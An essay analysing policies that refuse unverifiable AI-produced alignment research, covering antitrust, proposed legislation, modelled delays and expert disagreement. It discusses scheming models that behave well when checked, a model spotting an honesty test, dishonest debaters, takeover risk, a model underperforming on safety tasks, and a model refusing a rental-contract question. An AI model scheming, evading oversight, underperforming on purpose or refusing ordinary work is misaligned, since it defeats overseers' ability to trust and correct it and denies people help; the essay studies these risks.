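A partial agreement is still worth having. If p is 30%, the chance of disaster is 9.5%, compared with 20% if everybody accepts unchecked results. But the game leaves out disasters caused by losing companies. If those can happen, the outsider's carelessness matters however unlikely it is to win. Amodei uses this argument to support legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that one company's defection could endanger everyone, even if most others operated safely.

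### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law. Amodei's September essay says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to release products more slowly are limiting output together. Good intentions are not a dependable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable.

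A company that adopts a verifiable-only policy by itself faces much less antitrust risk, since it has agreed nothing with anyone. A matching commitment is riskier because the features that make it work, such as naming the rivals and stating what happens if they cheat, also make it look like an offer to restrict output if the rivals do the same. Companies could reduce the risk by each publishing its own policy and letting evaluators report publicly, without negotiating the terms in private. They could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object, although its answer would not stop customers from suing.

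Antitrust concerns about an agreement to slow down are reasonable, because two leading companies could also be using it to protect their profits from competition with each other, and the public would have trouble telling the difference. Legislation avoids most of this problem, because a company that obeys a rule has not made an agreement with its rivals, and companies are generally free to lobby together for such a rule.

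### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei set out five principles for frontier AI legislation. As Stanton lists them, the first would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and would let the government block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would require embedded evaluators.

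The fourth would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The fifth would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei had considered a cap on computing power for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. He thinks this would reward companies for making models safer, rather than only slow the companies down.

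The principles deal with several weaknesses of a voluntary policy. They apply to every frontier company under the same law, including the third developer, and they back the evaluators with a penalty. They also cover internal use, which matters most when AI is doing the research.

They would not by themselves create a verifiable-only policy. Under the second principle, as Stanton reports it, the government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. If officials have to show that the risk is unacceptable, they cannot block a model when nobody can tell whether it is. To support a verifiable-only policy, a legislature would have to make the developer show, by listed checks, that the risk is acceptable. Lifland expects contested judgements either way, given the state of the science, but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to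 trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The wait has a related weakness, because the law can enforce a fixed number of days but their passing doesn't show that the model is safe. It would be better as a minimum, with the company required to wait at least 60 days, and longer if a listed question was still open. annawang suggests starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, because problems that appear only in swarms of agents or over long tasks take more time to find.

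Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require a model to have been in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. Millions of users would find faults that a company's own testers miss. For failures that show up in ordinary use, this could be one of the best tests available. It would be less useful for detecting scheming, because a model hiding an objective might behave well for 90 days. The company would also have to release the model before knowing whether it was scheming.

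Congress may not act in time. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. States could also act. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm even when they had complied with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that it includes no role for government and no enforcement.

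### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project's models suggest that the waits would delay superintelligence by months at most. Lifland reports the project's estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself.

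| Restriction | What it delays | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
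| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A 60-day wait for each new model causes a total delay of more than 60 days, because the waits add up. The total is less than 60 days per model, because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

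A simple example shows both effects. Suppose four equal steps separate today's AI from superintelligence, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The steps take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, or 15 in total. Now suppose the company must wait two months before using each new model for the next step. During the wait it uses the previous model, which is half as fast, so each wait adds one month. The three waits raise the total to 18 months. If all research stopped during each wait, the total would be 21. Häggström's earlier figure of 84 days for Anthropic's 14-day wait is based on a complete stop, which is one reason it is higher than 37 days.

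The waits also add up, so they delay later milestones more than earlier ones. This explains most of the difference between Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has little effect in the model because it happens only once, and any better algorithms that researchers find during the delay are still available when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A 15% cap on computing power has a much larger effect because it limits researchers' experiments for as long as it is in force.

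All these figures depend on a forecast of what would happen without the restriction. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the restriction begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changes a different assumption in the model, making AI slower to acquire the judgement needed to tell whether a measured improvement is useful in practice, because that judgement is hard to supervise. Changing this one uncertain assumption delays AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is far longer than any of the proposed waits. If ronbodkin is right, developers would have more time to check results, but AI would also be bad at helping them.

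### How much time is needed

In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively, but he thinks current models offer almost endless insight into what goes wrong. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals in their present form would not provide that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Westover proposes a wait of about that length as a stopgap, by banning the use of any model from the last six months for AI research.

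The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be far too little. According to Lifland, making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. The project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano also wants a pause, lasting until alignment and security are in a much better state. Häggström wants the leading companies to stop even if nobody joins them, a position its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

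The two sides disagree partly about what kind of problem is left. If researchers can answer the remaining questions by studying present models, two years of experiments could settle many of them, especially with AI doing the work. But extra months with today's models help much less if the most important questions are conceptual or concern abilities that no present model has. The two sides also seem to disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Greatly reducing a risk and making it very small can be different aims, and cutting a 20% risk to 5% would achieve only the first.

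China matters to both sides because it is the outsider that American law can't reach. Amodei would keep it behind by controlling exports of chips and chip-making equipment, limiting its use of foreign data centres, and better protecting model weights and algorithms. In the three-developer game, these measures lower p, so American companies can risk holding back. A domestic slowdown might also lower p. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

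A treaty would instead bring China into the agreement, but the measures that keep it behind could make that harder. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, both told Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. Amodei wants both cooperation and export controls, and he welcomed a hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting AI incidents. Inspection would require far more cooperation than a hotline. Inspectors could perhaps count chips and check which models run on them, but neither government is likely to let the other's experts examine how its companies decide that a result is sound. It would therefore be much easier for a treaty to support a verifiable-only policy, by giving developers in both countries time, than to require one.

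Any such agreement would also have to state how long the restraint lasts. A deployment gate needs no time limit, since it blocks deployment until somebody has an answer. But companies, legislatures and foreign governments will be reluctant to accept a restriction with no end date, and one with a fixed end date may expire before anyone has the answer. One compromise, which Amodei proposes, is an agency with the power to extend the restriction. The agency would have no product to sell, but it would face the same pressure to accept a convincing answer that nobody could check.

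## What happens to the unverifiable problems when the policy breaks

Commitments, waiting periods and laws can give a developer time, but somebody still has to work on the questions whose answers nobody can check. Under a verifiable-only policy, AI can suggest ideas, but people have to decide which are right. If the policy breaks, the developer's options for handling the questions still open depend heavily on how much work people have already done on them.

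### While the policy holds

Suppose a developer's open safety questions would take its staff five years without AI, four on checkable work and one on conceptual questions. If AI does the checkable work twenty times as fast, it finishes in about ten weeks. The conceptual questions still take a year, so their share of the total time rises from a fifth to more than four-fifths. Managers who once considered them minor now see them as the main obstacle to the next release.

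The developer could move people from the checkable work to the conceptual questions, but only if someone has noticed those questions. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment before it is solved. Researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems, so few people work on them.

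A problem can be legible even if nobody can check a proposed answer to it, and the combination matters for what a gate can do:

| | People can check an answer | Nobody can check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders see the problem | AI probably solves it quickly | The gate stays shut until the policy breaks or people find a way to check |
| Leaders miss the problem | Researchers could solve it once someone points it out | The model passes the gate with the question unasked |

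The question of whether the next model is scheming belongs in the top right corner. One of Dai's examples, listed in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, probably belongs in the bottom right. He thinks AI needs to be good at philosophy before people can safely use it for safety research, and that hardly anybody is working on this. A company could follow its policy perfectly without ever asking about this problem.

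Dai argues that if leaders delay deployment only until the problems they understand are solved, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the others. He therefore thinks work on highly legible problems may be worth little or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for problems they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders don't wait, solving legible problems doesn't make deployment happen sooner, and Dai's worry largely disappears. But a deployment gate makes leaders wait until the questions on its list are answered, so his argument is strongest for developers that have adopted a strict policy. Each listed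 question that AI helps to answer brings the model closer to release, whether or not the list is complete.

Paul Christiano's reply, as Dai reconstructs it, is that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. Learning to align current models, for example, builds skills that researchers will need for much more capable ones. This seems right for many problems and is a good reason to keep working on the legible ones, but it doesn't help with a problem that nobody has started on.

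In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai doubts that people could make every problem on his list legible to those who need to understand it, even with enormous effort. He hopes that future AI advisers might understand the problems instead, but many of the problems are philosophical, so he returns to the question of whether AI can do philosophy well. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covers whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. A verifiable-only policy could easily widen that gap, because it gives a developer more use for AI in those three fields.

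### After a break

Suppose a company has spent a year studying what evidence would show that a model will behave well once it has real power. Its AI systems produced a persuasive answer months ago, but no one has found a way to check it. A rival is about to release a much better model, and the company decides it can't wait any longer.

If a company accepts an unverifiable answer to an alignment question and the answer is wrong, the immediate danger is a misaligned model in use. Accepting the answer also makes the error harder to correct. While the question was open, the company had people working on it and probably monitored the model closely because of it. Once the company records the question as answered, those people move to other work, the monitoring starts to look like an unnecessary expense, and the next team treats the answer as established. A researcher would need unusual confidence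 to ask for six months to reopen the question.

The answer could also be right, in which case the company is safer than it has good reason to believe. This is clearly better, but the answer may not stay right. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people and models often reach an answer by instinct and make up the reasoning afterwards. An AI could therefore give a correct answer with a bad argument, and the company would not know which changes in its next model would make the answer false.

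Nor would the company learn much from seeing nothing go wrong. Suppose it gives the answer a 60% chance of being right, and a wrong answer would cause visible trouble within a year only one time in ten. After a quiet year, the chance that the answer is right is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.63

The year has added about two and a half percentage points. Most managers would feel much more reassured than that and would probably accept the next unverified answer more readily.

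Instead of accepting any answer, the company could decide that the question never mattered. This is the easiest option, because nobody has to defend an argument about the model. Someone only has to say that the question was too speculative to delay a release, and few people will understand it well enough to object. Occasionally the dismissal would be right. Physicists never had to work out the properties of the luminiferous aether, because it didn't exist. But a company that drops a question as unimportant should be able to say what it has learned since listing it, beyond the fact that the question is hard.

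The company could also stop developing more capable models. That would leave the question visibly unresolved, but stopping gets harder the longer a company waits. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, told Patel that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be costly and painful. If a company built a very powerful model and then delayed deploying it, he thinks there is a good chance that somebody would steal the model or that the techniques for building it would leak. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

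Irving thinks stopping would have a smaller economic cost than many people fear. Businesses are still learning to use the models they already have, so he expects huge growth even if all training of new models ended. He also told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown would need fewer than ten people to agree, including the heads of the AI companies and a few national leaders. He argued that one company stopping alone might bring the others much closer to agreeing. He said none of the chief executives wants to hear that argument, and he called their preference for acting only together "very convenient".

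### Why people might not find the errors

The worst of these outcomes is a wrong answer that everyone believes, and its likelihood depends on whether reviewers would catch the mistake. Human alignment researchers also make undetected mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect mistakes in AI-produced research to be harder to find.

The most basic problem is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that people miss, and more training could make these harder to spot.

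AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to struggle with these even when they would be simple to correct. For example, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues. A model taking an honesty test might notice that another AI wrote it, guess that it was a test, and behave better than usual. A careful reviewer would see nothing wrong with the test, because people can't detect the clue.

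They give three other reasons. AI can produce so much research that an overall safety assessment draws on far more papers than people could connect in their heads. Those papers are also more likely to share mistakes, because the same model wrote them. Finally, some solutions for superintelligence may depend on arguments people cannot follow, because an AI might reason with concepts that have no human equivalent or rely on patterns it learned from more data than anyone could read in a lifetime.

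Developers can do more about some of these problems than others. They can limit how many papers an assessment relies on, and they can study strange mistakes until the mistakes become familiar. Training on weaker approval signals, or on none, would reduce the optimisation pressure but make the AI somewhat less useful. Developers have no comparable remedy for an argument that no human can follow, so they have to either do without the argument or trust the AI.

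John Wentworth takes the point about optimisation further, arguing that training on biased human judgement rewards an AI for exploiting the bias. With enough training, the highest-scoring answers will be those that exploit it most effectively, whether or not the AI intends to deceive anyone.

A simple model gives some idea of how serious this could be. Suppose reviewers' rating of an argument is its true quality plus its appeal to their biases:

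rating = quality + appeal

Suppose also that quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. An AI writes 100 arguments and submits the one with the highest rating. On average, that argument is about 1.8 standard deviations above the typical one in both quality and appeal. It is much better than most, but the reviewers think its lead in quality over the typical argument is twice as large as it is.

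If appeal varies three times as much as quality, the winning argument is 0.8 standard deviations better than average but looks 7.9 standard deviations better. Nine-tenths of the apparent improvement comes from the reviewers' biases. Adding reviewers would reduce the effect of biases that differ between them, but not of biases they share.

So selection can improve quality even when reviewers are biased, which is easy to forget when reading Wentworth's argument. How much it improves depends on the kind of work. When reviewers can run the code, bad programs are hard to mistake for good ones, and the improvement is mostly real. On conceptual questions, where good arguments are hard to tell from merely impressive ones, appeal could easily vary more than quality. The long reviews with informed critics that Christiano relies on would probably make appeal vary less for many technical questions, but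 critics can't point out biases they share with the reviewers.

Irving has seen something similar in games. A Go program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work only on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a decent amateur, told 80,000 Hours that he gets worse at Go if he plays too many weak opponents. A strong Go player can quickly expose these bad habits. To expose similar habits in an AI, alignment researchers would need a better judge than the one they trained it to please, and on these questions they may not have one.

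### Why trial and error may not correct them

Later work often exposes errors that reviewers miss, as it did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are often hard to test, and that it doesn't guarantee steady progress. A field can become less reliable for a while, and at any given time people might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

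If a model misbehaves in a minor way because developers accepted a wrong answer, they can go back and find the mistake, as has happened fairly often with current models. But the most important answers concern models capable of irreversible harm, and a model that is hiding an objective has a strong reason to avoid minor failures first. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that AI has to perform these tasks reliably the first time.

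Irving also thinks behaviour might change abruptly as models pass human ability. All the evidence so far comes from models that people can mostly supervise. He sees no strong reason to expect a model that cheats in small ways to become good when it gets the chance to do something much worse.

In an interview, Irving described three ways to get evidence early, which he calls "buying the future". Researchers can study the most capable models available, as the big companies mostly do. They can design small experiments to reproduce a problem they expect with superintelligence. Or they can describe a superintelligent system mathematically and prove what would happen under given assumptions. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that plans to have AI do much of this theoretical work, because a computer can check the proofs. This would make it possible to check answers to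 some questions that nobody can check now, which is the best outcome for those questions under a policy of refusing unverifiable results. But people would still have to judge whether the mathematical description resembled a real system.

### Relaxing the policy on purpose

A developer could plan in advance to rely on some unverified answers once it has enough evidence that the AI producing them deserves trust, based on how it built the AI and how the AI behaves. This would be an alternative to refusing unverified answers forever or accepting them in a panic.

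Developers would turn to this kind of evidence because better ways of checking the work itself may not be enough. AI can help people check AI's work, an approach researchers call scalable oversight, but Carlsmith doubts that it could enable a person with no training to evaluate new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that if a developer splits a hard judgement into easier ones, some of the parts will still need judgement. People would also have to combine the results, and existing oversight methods don't handle correlated evidence well.

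Another obstacle appeared in experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. As Irving described them to 80,000 Hours, two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, and could prevent all but one by changing the rules. In the remaining one, the dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that if there were a real flaw, the honest debater could point it out.

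Irving says researchers still have no good solution to this problem, and that it could affect any method in which AI helps people check AI. Testing current models would not show how bad the problem gets, because their debates break down after a few turns. A superintelligent model could presumably sustain a debate for much longer.

The alternative is what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. The developer tests its AI on many tasks where people can check the answers, studies how the AI's behaviour changes across kinds of task, and looks inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. If the AI works carefully and honestly wherever people can check, and continues to as tasks become harder to check, that is some reason to trust it on questions where people can't check at all. Carlsmith thinks such behavioural evidence could be extremely powerful, even without much understanding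 of the model's internals, provided the AI isn't scheming. A scheming AI could behave well on every task it expected people to check.

A model's behaviour doesn't always carry over from one task to another as people expect. Around 2022, Irving worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers remained inoffensive, but it would write horribly racist poems. More capable models probably generalise better, but Irving was not convinced that anyone should count on it. He had recently asked Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

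Bowkis and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix with more testing. Suppose a developer wants an AI that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. The developer can't easily grade such experiments, so it trains the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because it can grade those predictions. Although the two tasks seem closely related, an AI could become excellent at predicting the results and still design bad experiments if the existing tests don't measure honesty very well. To find out, the developer would have to grade the experiments, which it can't easily do.

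Carlsmith proposes that a developer start by using AI for experimental alignment research, where people are fairly good at telling good work from bad. The developer can then use much of that AI labour to work out how to check everything else. AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on how behaviour carries over between tasks, test oversight methods, improve interpretability tools, and search for better ways to detect scheming. The developer would rely on AI for conceptual research only after this, when it would have much better evidence than it has today.

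This is probably the best use of a verifiable-only policy, because all of that preparatory work is checkable. It gives the policy a purpose beyond keeping out bad answers, and it gives people who want to go faster a goal. It could still fail if the final step, from checkable to uncheckable questions, is larger than all the steps before it. Carlsmith's other worry is that there may not be enough time, since AI might get good at experimental science only late in an intelligence explosion.

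A planned relaxation could end in hand-off, when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the research. Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), one of the plans that Bowkis and colleagues draw on, makes hand-off depend on whether the AI is capable enough to do the work and whether the developer has good grounds to trust it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has written about deferring to AIs, would hand off to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable AIs might do the job better but would be harder for people to assess.

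Clymer and Greenblatt treat hand-off as a decision somebody makes at a particular moment. Companies may instead hand off gradually, by leaving people nominally in charge of work they no longer understand. Carlsmith points out that even when people could still make research safer, a developer would have to weigh that against being slower than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expects very strong forces to push people towards the larger step of giving AI control of the future, and remarks that not planning a handover is "not a plan". In research too, a developer that hasn't decided what evidence would justify hand-off will probably hand off anyway when the pressure becomes too great.

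A developer knows more about its AI's reliability when it relaxes the policy as planned than when it breaks the policy suddenly. In a planned relaxation, it would have measured how often the AI is wrong on similar questions, and it could start by using answers whose effects it can reverse. It could also keep people working independently on a sample of the same questions and compare results. In a sudden break, it has to decide by a deadline on the basis of a persuasive document. A rival may not see much difference, though, and people inside the company could describe a break as a planned relaxation done early. The developer should therefore state the maximum error rate and the minimum number of test questions beforehand, and let someone outside the company confirm that the AI met both requirements.

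### Whether a strict policy makes a break worse

A serious objection to a verifiable-only policy is that it leaves a developer unprepared for when it stops following the policy. A developer that has never used AI for conceptual research will have no training data for that work and won't know how AI fails at it, yet will start relying on AI for it at the worst possible time.

A company that spent another two years ignoring tasks that people are bad at judging would not suddenly become good at them. Bowkis and colleagues say researchers have put considerable effort into training AI for such tasks and have made minimal progress. Carlsmith lists a shortage of data among the main reasons that automated alignment research could fall short, because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

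Invented numbers help weigh the objection. Suppose a company that avoids all conceptual work by AI has a 30% chance of breaking its policy, and would accept a wrong answer 60% of the time if it did. Its overall chance of relying on a wrong answer is 18%. Suppose a second company has studied such work for years and would accept a wrong answer only 30% of the time after a break. But having capable conceptual AI at hand makes a break more tempting, so its chance of breaking the policy is 50%, and its overall risk is 15%. With these numbers, studying the work lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a break stays below 60%.

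But a company can study how often unverifiable answers are wrong without relying on any of them, so this research wouldn't break a verifiable-only policy. The objection is therefore a good argument against a wider ban on asking AI for conceptual work, but a weak one against the policy itself.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to do such studies. Researchers could give an AI the first half of the records from a finished project too recent for it to have learned about, have it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what people eventually found. They could test whether AI help leads non-experts to the experts' answer on a problem that only experts can judge. One AI could hide errors in a large collection of papers while a team of people and other AIs tries to find them, which would over time produce a catalogue of the errors that reviewers miss. A developer could also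 vary how people and AIs divide the work and see which arrangement gets the right answer most often.

These studies share a weakness because people can score an AI only on questions that somebody has already settled. If an AI gets 45 out of 50 right, its true success rate on such questions is probably between about 79% and 96%, but its success rate on questions that nobody has settled could be much lower. The studies would still expose an AI that did badly even on settled questions, which would be reason enough not to rely on it. According to *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), people learned in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A developer would much rather find this out before it needs the model's help.

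Incentives are a bigger problem than rules. A company under pressure will give its computing power to research that can help it meet a requirement for moving ahead, and studies of conceptual AI work won't do that for a long time. The developer could reserve a fixed share of computing power for these studies, though OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is a discouraging precedent.

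A strict policy also wouldn't keep AI from getting better at fuzzy tasks, because companies have commercial reasons to train it on them. Irving expects companies to move gradually from tasks with clear answers to less clear ones by buying data, having models criticise their own work and learning from how customers use the models. He thinks AI's ability at the fuzzier tasks will lag by less than a few years. By the time a policy breaks, AI will probably be able to write very impressive conceptual research, but a company that had ignored the unverifiable problems would have no measurements of how often that research is wrong.

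### How much experts disagree

Experts disagree about whether any amount of preparation would be enough. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, at a conference on alignment theory. Yudkowsky opened with the view that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

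Yudkowsky's position is much like the one he and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a year earlier in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). They wrote that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding. On this view, stopping is the only outcome of a break that would leave anyone safe, and it makes little difference whether a developer breaks its policy suddenly or relaxes it carefully, because people who can't align a superintelligence themselves would also misjudge the evidence about the AI they wanted to trust.

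Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he isn't optimistic about what companies are doing now. He describes their plan as training models to have a good character, having models help supervise themselves, and watching them closely. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He and Dario Amodei argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable, and Irving was much less willing to rely on that. If Amodei is right, an AI's good behaviour on checkable work is strong evidence of how it behaves on work that can't be checked, and a planned relaxation of the policy could come fairly soon.

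Christiano's view in November was between Yudkowsky's and Amodei's. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of AI's work to help for the next few model generations. He doubts that any single approach will be enough after that, but a developer could combine several, and the odds would be better if those failed for different reasons. Christiano also said that the risk of an AI takeover within a year would be well above 10% if developers went at full speed, without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving in that time. If nearly all of the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, the chance of people losing control when it arrived at that speed would be more than 30%.

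These are personal judgements, which are no easier to check than the AI arguments that a verifiable-only policy rejects. The sources are not independent either, since Irving helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and worked on related problems with Christiano. Still, people who disagree so much about how hard alignment is agree about the pace. Asked when AI development should slow down, Irving said "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He also thinks the methods that succeed in aligning superintelligence may be two to ten times slower than those that fail. A developer with a few months to spare could use the slower methods, but one in an all-out race would probably choose the faster ones, especially if an AI had written a good argument that they were safe.
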